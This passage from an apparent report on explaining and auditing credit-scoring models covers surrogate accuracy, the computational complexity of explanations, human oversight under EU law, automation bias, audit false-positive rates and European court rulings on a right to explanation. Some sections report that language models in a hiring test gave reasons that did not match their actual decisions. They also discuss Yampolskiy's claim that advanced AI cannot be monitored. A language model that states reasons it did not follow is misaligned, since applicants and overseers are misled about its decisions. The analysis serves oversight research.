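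Part of the difficulty lies in the models rather than the readers. Take the last term out of the loan formula:

z = −1 + 1.0 × income − 0.8 × missed payments

This version is easier to remember, and it matches the lender's scores for every applicant except newcomers with missed payments. If they make up 4% of applicants, it is right for the other 96%. But it gives the refused applicant a score of 0.2, which would mean approval. Shortening a description tends to remove behaviour that affects few people, and that may be what an auditor is looking for.

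A short explanation leaves out more when a model combines many small effects. Suppose a score is the sum of one large yes/no input, worth +1 or −1, and 100 small ones, each worth +0.1 or −0.1. The inputs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the lender approves scores of 0 or above. An explanation that includes only the large input has an R² of 0.5 and gets about 16% of decisions wrong. Each small input added raises R² by just 0.005, so reaching 0.95 takes 91 terms. A better choice of terms would not shorten the list, because the small inputs all matter equally. A faithful surrogate can therefore have more than a hundred terms, as Astra's typically did for the stroke models. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a very large number of simple rules also prevents a person from working out the decision.

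A counting argument from information theory shows that better wording cannot always solve this. With 25 yes/no inputs there are 2²⁵ possible files, about 33.6 million. A model can approve or refuse each file, so there are 2 to the power of 33.6 million possible models. Descriptions of k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ models. Almost all these models therefore have no exact description much shorter than 33.6 million bits, or about 4.2 million characters of text. If the description may be wrong about 5% of the files, the required length falls by only about 29%.

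Description length limits how short an exact summary of an arbitrary model can be, in any language or notation. This limit concerns all possible models, and the ones people train are rare exceptions. Description length also doesn't measure how well people understand a particular model. A model's weights describe it completely, and they can be few. Nusrat and Nusrat's radiotherapy networks had 433 weights and biases, or less than 14,000 bits at 32 bits each. Such a network fits on a few pages, but a person cannot tell from them what it will do.

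### The computation behind an exact explanation

Explaining one decision takes far fewer words than describing the whole model, but finding the explanation can be hard. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to answer several questions that an explainer might face. One is how to find a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Under the loan formula, someone with an income of 1.5 and one missed payment is refused however long she has lived at her address, so those two facts are a sufficient reason. For the refused applicant, whose income is 2.0, a sufficient reason must include all three facts, because changing any one of them could get her the loan.

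| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs whose change flips the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many files with these facts does the model approve? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

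"Polynomial" means the computing time grows moderately with the size of the model. For problems with the other labels, every known method can take time that grows exponentially, and most computer scientists believe no better method exists. Problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are probably even harder than those in NP.

Every question is at least as hard to answer for neural networks as for trees or linear models, which agrees with the common view that neural networks are harder to explain. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree, although following one applicant through the tree is easy. Counting approvals exactly is hard for both linear models and neural networks, but approximating the count well is hard only for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues also show, under a further unproven assumption, that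 finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

The proofs cover the worst case for explaining single decisions by models with yes/no inputs. With 25 such inputs, a computer can try all 33.6 million possible files. The results also measure the difficulty of computing an explanation rather than of understanding the model. Most of these questions are easy to answer for a linear model with 300 inputs, but nobody could keep that model in mind. So Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the definitive measure of interpretability. For a large neural network, though, their results are a good reason to doubt any claim that an explainer has found the shortest exact reason for a refusal. The lender should have to say how the explainer checked this claim.

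### The claim that nobody can comprehend advanced systems

Some writers think the limits are much tighter. In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) argues that advanced AI systems cannot be monitored well enough to predict some of their capabilities before they appear. His reasons are that the systems produce behaviour beyond human comprehension, that they act faster than people can react, and that new behaviour can emerge from parts that look harmless individually. He argues that this also holds when the monitors are AI systems. If the same were true of decision models, automated auditing would have little point.

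Yampolskiy counts a system as highly monitorable only if predictions are accurate for every input. An auditor that relies on queries can't meet that standard even for a credit model, because it could miss a rule that applies only to one exact loan amount. But someone who can't predict everything a model will do may still know a great deal about it. Astra found almost every planted flaw in the stroke models, though it could not guarantee how they would behave for every possible patient. Yampolskiy himself allows that researchers may be able to predict the development of specific capabilities.

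His reasons also apply to some systems more than others. Slow human reactions hardly matter when a lender can hold back a refusal until the next day. A credit model returns one number per file however complex it is, so it has little room for surprising new abilities. The argument is stronger for a language model that reads letters. Human reaction times and comprehension are not evidence of what an AI monitor can follow, so the part of his claim about AI monitors needs separate support.

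### Rudin's case for readable models

A lender could avoid most of these problems by not using a complex model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that if an explanation always matched the complex model, the lender could use the explanation as its model instead, and that any other explanation is wrong for some people. Rudin also holds that complex models are often no more accurate than simpler ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised inputs. Her main example is a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

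A fair amount of evidence supports her point about accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite half a dozen studies in which simple models did as well as complex ones, and their own two-input model was almost exactly as accurate as their eight-input model. Liu and Yang's four kinds of stroke model were also about equally accurate. Many credit models use this sort of data, and the lender can check whether a simple model would do as well in its own case by training a readable model on the same records and comparing the two on applicants left out of the training data.

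The case for using readable models is weaker for letters, photographs and recordings, because a pixel or word means little alone and a short formula over pixels would predict badly. Some models also have readable parts but are too large for a person to understand as a whole, such as a decision tree with 1,023 questions.

Rudin's argument about faithfulness applies only to a surrogate for the whole model. A statement about one decision, such as a sufficient reason or a counterfactual that the lender has checked, can be short and still exactly true of a black box.

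The apartment experiments partly support Rudin, even though the readable model made people worse at catching errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments by looking at the model's coefficients, which showed them at once that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A human auditor with time to study a readable model can learn things from it that a reviewer with a queue of files may not. That seems a good enough reason to make the lender justify using anything more complex for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data.

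### The comparison with human decision-makers

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (Zerilli et al., 2019) responds to demands for transparency by arguing that society should not expect a more detailed kind of explanation from machines than it accepts from people. Human decision-makers are also opaque, and they are often wrong about why they acted. Nobody expects a loan officer to describe the brain activity behind a decision. Society accepts explanations in terms of reasons, such as "her income was too low for the repayments".

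Tracing every weight is the wrong standard for explaining a model's decision. Few applicants would want such an explanation, and it would not help them contest a refusal. But there are good reasons to require a fuller explanation of a model's decision than of a loan officer's. One is that testing a model takes little work. A lender can rerun it on the same file with a single entry changed, whereas an officer who has already seen the file can't judge it afresh. Another is that a model applies the same rule at every branch, so a prejudice against newcomers would affect all the newcomers who apply. If one of a bank's 200 loan officers has that prejudice, it affects only that officer's applicants, who might do better at another branch.

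People's stated reasons describe their thinking and also constrain their later decisions. An officer who rejects an applicant for low income can expect questions if she then approves someone who earns less. A language model's stated reasons constrain it only if somebody compares them with its other decisions. Human recruiters might well have been no more candid than the language models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, but that is a reason to test human decisions more where possible, rather than to test models less.

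People do not necessarily hold machines to a higher standard than human experts in practice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told 197 participants that the black-box estimates came from a human expert. These participants followed the estimates about as closely as participants who knew a model had produced them.

### What a layered explanation can offer

A person who will never grasp the whole model can still understand parts of it. A layered explanation begins with a short statement and adds detail only when the reader asks for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose hiding a model's internals until the user wants them. For the refused applicant, the layers might be these:

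1. The lender refused her because her score was −0.3 and it requires 0. It used an income of 2.0, one missed payment and a stay of under a year.
2. With an income of 2.3, no missed payment or a year at her address, and everything else the same, it would have approved her.
3. It approves newcomers with one missed payment if their income is at least 2.3, and settled applicants with the same record from 1.8.
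4. An expert acting for her can see the full surrogate, its error rate and the results of the latest audit.

The first layer lets her find a wrong entry in her file, and the second shows her what to change. The third lets her predict the decision for people in a similar position and see that the lender treats newcomers more strictly. She still could not predict the model's output for an applicant with a very different file, or judge whether the stricter treatment is justified.

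With a complex model, the lender could confirm the second layer with three queries. The third layer would become an approximation, so the lender should state how often it is wrong. The lender should also test each layer against the model, not only against the layer below.

None of the experiments above compared a layered explanation with a single text, so it is unclear how much applicants would learn from a layered one. A lender could test this by showing some applicants three altered versions of their own file and asking which ones the lender would approve. It would learn more from the number of correct answers than from asking whether the letter was clear.

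## Human oversight that relies on an automated auditor

European law relies on people to catch mistakes made by decision models they may not understand. An automated auditor could help by showing a human reviewer where a model goes wrong. How much it helps depends on how often its warnings are right, and on whether the reviewer has the time and authority to act on them.

### What the rules require of reviewers

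Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems for uses the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the National Law Review, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness.

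Article 14 requires that people be able to do all this, but this does not guarantee that they will. An auditor could help them most with understanding the system's limits. A loan officer working through a queue of files is unlikely to discover that the model is too strict with newcomers, but she could learn it from an audit report.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A decision falls outside the article if a human reviewer intervenes meaningfully. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, addresses what counts as meaningful. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the final guidance that July. Both the draft and the final guidance cover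 people, technology and design, process, and governance.

Under the draft, reviewers need permission to overrule the algorithm and must do so when necessary. They should be able to consider facts that the algorithm lacks. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. If reviewers cannot make such judgements, the decision may still count as solely automated. They also need enough time for each case, and the organisation should not punish them for mistakes. In another example, a manager sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to correct the system.

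The draft also suggests ways to keep reviewers alert. They can decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, or receive randomly chosen cases mixed in with those the algorithm selected. The organisation can also give them deliberately wrong outputs and check whether they object, which the draft calls mystery shopping. This tests the human reviewer much as planted flaws test an automated auditor.

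### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on behalf of 171 drivers, according to PPC Land (2026). The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the software suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, for example for supposedly taking detours to inflate fares. The Dutch regulator found that low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Drivers lost their income from the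 platform before anyone had looked at their cases. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the breach to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) confirmed in November that Uber had appealed, so a court may still reduce or annul the fine.

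The authority found no human review at all, so the case gives little guidance on a lender whose reviewers approve every refusal within seconds. The National Law Review article describes such nominal review as unlikely to be sufficient, and the Dutch guidance supports this view. An automated auditor might have found that Uber's fraud detector was wrong about certain routes, but it would not have changed the finding against Uber, because approval by a second machine is not human intervention.

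The rule may also change. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, even where a person could have made them.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that such policies can do harm. The evidence suggests, he writes, that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because a government can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. The government can also blame the reviewer if something goes wrong.

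Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to examine and reject that case before the agency goes ahead. He does not conclude that governments should remove the reviewers.

The weaker step is the claim that people cannot do the job, because it describes how they have performed so far, mostly without good tools. Better tools might change the result, which is the best argument for giving reviewers an automated auditor. But an auditor that did not improve their decisions would make Green's second problem worse, since the lender could cite both a human reviewer and an independent audit in defence of a bad model. Green's demand for evidence should therefore apply to the reviewers and auditor together, and the lender should have to show that its reviewers catch more errors with the auditor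 than without it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

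Explanations do not reliably protect people from wrong recommendations. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a European Data Protection Supervisor report on human oversight, cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation.

The report also describes a study closer to the loan example, in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A warning that a model discriminates may therefore achieve little if the reviewer believes her employer prefers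 the model's answer.

Pressure from above can have the same effect without bias in the reviewer's judgement. Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check.

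Organisations often measure oversight by how often reviewers disagree with the machine, but this figure is hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If the system were wrong 5% of the time, officers could reach that figure either by catching every error or by overruling one recommendation in 20 at random. Inserting known errors would distinguish the two. A single average can also hide differences between groups. PPC Land reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation described reviewers who follow the algorithm for some groups of people and use their own judgement for others.

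The EDPS adds that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. A more accurate decision model can therefore make its reviewers worse at spotting the errors that remain.

### Whether a second system's warning helps

In experiments for *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) showed some participants a second opinion alongside an AI system's recommendation. Those participants followed wrong recommendations less often, but they also rejected more of the right ones. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI model. When participants could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, they sometimes relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

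Hospitals have used automated warnings for much longer. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many overrides were justified because the alert did not apply to the patient, but doctors who routinely dismiss alerts may also dismiss important ones.

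Results are better when the reviewer can check the warning. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise computer code. Human reviewers working with this critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. A programmer can look at the line of code and see whether the criticism is right. Participants in the apartment experiments could also check at a glance the specific warning that a flat had an unusual combination of rooms.

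A warning that "the model may be unfair to newcomers" is of little use to a loan officer because she cannot tell from it which refusals to reconsider. In the earlier example, the formula subtracts 1.3 for a newcomer's missed payment, but repayment records justify subtracting only 0.9. Correcting the formula would reverse the refusals of newcomers with one missed payment and an income from 1.9 up to 2.3. The lender could attach the warning to only those files, which include the refused applicant's.

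### How often a warning would be right

The following calculation is an illustration, because nobody knows how many credit models are seriously flawed. Suppose a regulator has an auditor examine 1,000 models and 5% of them, or 50, have a serious flaw. Take the auditor's error rates from Liu and Yang's stroke test. Astra found 96% of the planted flaws, but it listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. If any listed problem counts as a flag, the auditor flags 48 of the flawed models and about 831 of the 950 sound ones. The probability that a flagged model is flawed is

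(0.05 × 0.96) / (0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 21/24) ≈ 5.5%

It was 5% before the audit, so the regulator has learned almost nothing from the flag.

Now let a model count as flagged only if the first problem on the list passes a programmed recheck. That happened in 6 of the 24 clean runs. The auditor now flags about 238 sound models, and if it still flags the same 48 flawed ones, the probability rises to

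(0.05 × 0.96) / (0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 6/24) ≈ 17%

The filter probably removes few correct detections, since Astra nearly always listed the planted flaw first. If a human auditor needs a day to investigate each flagged model, finding one flawed model takes about 18 days without the filter and six with it. The filter also makes a clean result more useful, because it lowers the share of unflagged models that are flawed from 1.7% to about 0.3%.

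The assumed share of flawed models matters at least as much as the filter:

| Share of models with a serious flaw | Flagged model is flawed, any listed problem | Flagged model is flawed, first problem confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 20% | 21% | 49% |

A regulator can raise the share of faulty models among those audited by starting with models that have already attracted complaints. If that share stays at 5%, most of the auditor's flags would be false once it flagged more than about one in 20 sound models.

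The 17% is uncertain even if the 5% is right. If the 24 clean runs were independent, the true rate of confirmed first problems could plausibly be as low as 12% or as high as 45%, which would change the 17% to about 30% or 10% respectively. The runs covered only eight models, so the real uncertainty is greater. "Sound" means only that nobody planted a flaw, so some of the problems confirmed in clean models may deserve correction, though most were probably too small to matter.

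### Filtering reports before a person reads them

Given these figures, reviewers should see the auditor's list only after it has gone through the programmed recheck that Liu and Yang suggest. The recheck should preferably use cases that the auditor did not choose.

Somebody also has to decide, before the audit, how large an error must be for the program to count it as a problem. Liu and Yang set their minimum at 0.25 in log-odds, but a lender would do better to count changed decisions, because an error of 0.25 can change the outcome for an applicant who scores −0.2 but not for one who scores −2. In the example of newcomers with a missed payment, the program would count the applicants with incomes from 1.9 up to 2.3. If they made up 1% of 100,000 applications a year, the report could give the effect as 1,000 wrongly refused loans, which a manager can weigh without knowing what log-odds are.

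Filtering can hide real faults. A threshold can remove a fault that affects few people, and a reviewer who sees only the first item will miss a second flaw in the same model. The lender should therefore keep the full list, have a human auditor examine a random sample of the discarded items, and run the audit again after each repair. But another run may miss the same flaw, as Astra's did in the stroke test.

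The order in which the reviewer sees information also matters. The Dutch draft warns of anchoring, in which the first piece of information people see shapes their later judgement. A reviewer who sees the decision model's "refuse" and then the auditor's warning may choose between them instead of judging the file herself. If she records her own view before seeing either, she can compare them with it. This takes longer, so it suits borderline files and a random sample of the others better than the whole queue.

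### Advising, blocking and reporting

A lender could have the auditor advise its human reviewers. This keeps a person in charge, and a wrong warning does little harm, but automation bias and pressure from managers can affect how reviewers respond to warnings. If the auditor misses a flaw, the lender should answer for the resulting refusals, because it chose the model and the auditor and set the reviewer's workload. The Dutch draft states that responsibility should not rest on the reviewer alone, and the EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats. A reviewer should answer for ignoring a clear warning that she had time to examine, but she can't be expected to find a flaw that both the lender and its auditor missed.

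The auditor could instead have the power to block a decision, so that nobody could ignore a warning because of a deadline. But under the filtered figures above, an auditor that could shut down whole models would stop a quarter of the sound ones. Letting it hold individual refusals in the affected group until a person has reviewed them would be safer, because a mistaken hold delays the applicant by perhaps a day, while she may lose the loan if a mistaken refusal goes through. The lender should be responsible for missed flaws here as well, though it may have a claim against the auditor's supplier if the product was worse than promised. The main danger is that staff come to treat every refusal the auditor doesn't hold as approved. The letter to the applicant should still come from someone with the authority to change the decision.

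In the third arrangement, the auditor reports to a regulator. This suits faults that the lender profits from, since a manager who benefits from a strict model has little reason to act on advice to relax it. A regulator can also compare lenders and notice when several models fail in the same way. But it is too slow to help an individual applicant, and it would need staff to investigate the 286 models flagged in the illustration. If the auditor misses a flaw, the lender should still be accountable to the applicants, and the regulator should be accountable to the public for choosing an inadequate test. The rules should state that a clean report is no defence for a flawed model, because otherwise lenders would have a reason to prefer auditors that find nothing.

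These arrangements can be combined. For a high-stakes model, it seems best to let the auditor hold doubtful refusals for a reviewer and send every confirmed fault to the regulator. The lender then can't hide a finding, and the applicant doesn't have to wait for an investigation to end.

### New York City's mandated audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an audit requirement can fail before anyone examines a model. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also notify the candidates and publish a summary of the results. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so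 an employer can publish a bad result and continue to use the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This may be because most of the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or because employers with worse results did not publish their audits.

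The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore claim that it needs no audit because its recruiters weigh the score against other criteria. An outsider cannot check this claim from the website.

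Enforcement has done little to correct the problem. The Office of the New York State Comptroller found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work because rejected candidates who receive no notice will not know that a tool scored them.

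A better auditor would not have changed these results, because most employers published no audit. The exemption is also a problem for anyone who sees human review as the main safeguard, because an employer can avoid an audit by claiming that a person makes the decision. The GDPR creates a similar incentive, because Article 22 does not cover decisions with meaningful human intervention. Regulators should not accept an organisation's claim of human review without evidence. They could require the organisation to record how often reviewers depart from the output, and test the reviewers with planted errors before granting the exemption.

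## What the law requires an organisation to explain

An organisation that claims a person makes its decisions may avoid an audit. In the European Union it may also avoid having to explain those decisions, because the GDPR's specific duty to explain applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone.

### Four articles and a recital

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell a person if it makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the processing is likely to mean for her. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks for the information.

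Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recitals are part of an EU law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rights by itself.

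The duty to give meaningful information applies "at least" in cases under Article 22, which could mean that a lender sometimes owes the information even when its staff take part in the decision. Amsterdam's court of appeal faced this question in cases about Uber and Ola drivers that it decided in 2023. A lender whose reviewers approve every refusal has an interest in the narrower reading, under which the duty covers only Article 22 cases.

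### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would effectively create a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They distinguished between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A lender explains its system by telling all applicants that a missed payment counts for more after a recent move, and explains a decision by telling one applicant which facts led to her refusal.

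The three authors argued that only the recital clearly provides for an explanation of a decision. Articles 13 and 14 take effect when the organisation collects or obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain, and Article 15 uses the same words. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. The refused applicant can hardly contest her refusal if she does not know which of her data the lender relied on.

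Neither side could cite a ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court had its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 in a case it decided in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

### Scores that another company supplies

That case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after the German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

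If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the refusal. SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained the score because lenders generally do not know how the agency computes it.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan, which was enough to meet this test. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation needs one of the three exceptions even if nobody objects.

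If the refused applicant's lender had bought her score of −0.3 from an agency, the agency would therefore have to explain it. It would still have to do so if a reviewer at the lender nearly always followed the scores. But the judgment sets no threshold for how often a lender must follow scores to count as drawing strongly on them. A lender that refuses 60% of people with low scores could still argue that it makes its own decisions.

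### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court and claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The court found that CK could not understand from this information how the agency had arrived at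 the score, and that the agency had not properly justified withholding the rest.

The agency then gave her nothing further. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused because it considered that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

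- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points

The expert also wanted the agency to give CK a list of scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. If the stated formula did not produce those scores, the agency had not told her the truth. The list would contain other people's data, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the agency could disguise their identities or show the list only to a court.

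There was good reason to want a check. The agency had given CK information, including the score, that indicated very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had led to a finding that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. It is as if the lender in the loan example had refused the applicant and then sent her a letter with a score of 1.5.

### What the court required

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. That settles the dispute for decisions under Article 22. In reasoning similar to Selbst and Powles's, the court held that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to contest it. It relied on recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so the right now rests on a binding article.

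The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data and let her understand which of her data the organisation used. It must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard on its own. But an organisation must still provide an explanation even if its model is complex.

The court did not go through the expert's list item by item. It cited guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that an organisation does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The expert wanted CK to be able to verify the explanation, while the court mainly wanted her to understand it. These aims can conflict, because a short, clear paragraph is easy to understand but doesn't let the reader check whether it is true, which was CK's problem from the start.

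According to the judgment, if the agency never showed CK the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she can demand it under her general right of access to her data, which also lets her check whether the data are correct. The agency must then explain how it arrived at that profile and why the result differed from the one it had shown her.

An organisation that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This must be done case by case, so the CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The year of scores on the expert's list could therefore reach a judge even if CK never saw it. A short script could check that one formula produces all of those scores.

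"Actually applied" presumably also refers to the version of the model that made the decision. If the lender refits its formula between the refusal and the applicant's request, it has to explain the old formula, which it can do only if it kept a copy.

### Testing the explainers against this standard

The CJEU did not consider attributions or surrogates, so their legal value is debatable. Bringas (2025), a thesis on automated decisions in European case law, distinguishes the legal requirements for explanations from the technical ones. An explainer can satisfy the technical requirements, such as the three properties that make Shapley values unique, and still fail the legal ones.

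Counterfactual explanations have the best support in the judgment. In paragraph 62, the CJEU accepts that a national court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. (Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the three people who proposed counterfactuals, had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation.) A counterfactual that the lender has checked is also exactly true of the model, rather than an approximation.

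A single counterfactual is probably not enough, however. The applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used, and a letter that mentions only her income omits her payment record and her address. A list of the inputs and all three counterfactuals would come much closer to meeting this requirement. A lender whose model uses 300 inputs has to choose which to include, and the judgment contains no rule for choosing them. Since the explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, it would be reasonable to require the lender to include at least the inputs most likely to be wrong or unlawful and those easiest to change.

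Attributions look more like reasons, but they compare the applicant with a baseline that the explainer introduced, and the lender's formula makes no such comparison. A letter that names the baseline could still be true, though many applicants would struggle to understand it. Stating the weights alone can also convey little. CK knew that the agency had weighted her data equally, but this did not explain her score.

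A surrogate raises the question of approximation most directly because, on a strict reading, it describes a procedure that nobody applied, since the lender used the decision model. But the CJEU accepts neither a bare formula nor a full list of steps as an explanation. A lawful explanation of a complex model therefore has to leave something out, so the court can hardly have meant to forbid all simplification.

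It seems more sensible to ask whether the simplified account is false about this person's case. The loan formula without its last term would approve the refused applicant. A lender that used this version to explain her refusal would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake, because the explanation would contradict the decision. The local surrogate, fitted to cases like hers, gets the decision right but leaves out the interaction. She would not learn that her missed payment counted for more because she had recently moved, which she would need to know to argue that this is unfair to newcomers.

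An approximation could therefore meet the standard if the lender tests it first. It should reproduce the actual decision for this applicant, and any claim in the letter about how a change to her file would affect the result should hold when the lender runs the changed file through the decision model. The lender should also disclose any interaction that substantially affected her score.

A language model can easily meet the requirement to use plain language. But the small models' texts often got the direction of an input's effect wrong, and a letter with that error states a reason that the lender did not apply. The lender can reduce this risk by giving the language model only facts already confirmed on the decision model.

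The problem is worse when a language model makes the decision and also writes the reasons for it. Its explanation can be concise and intelligible but describe a procedure the model did not follow, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test.

### The Dutch regulator's draft guidance

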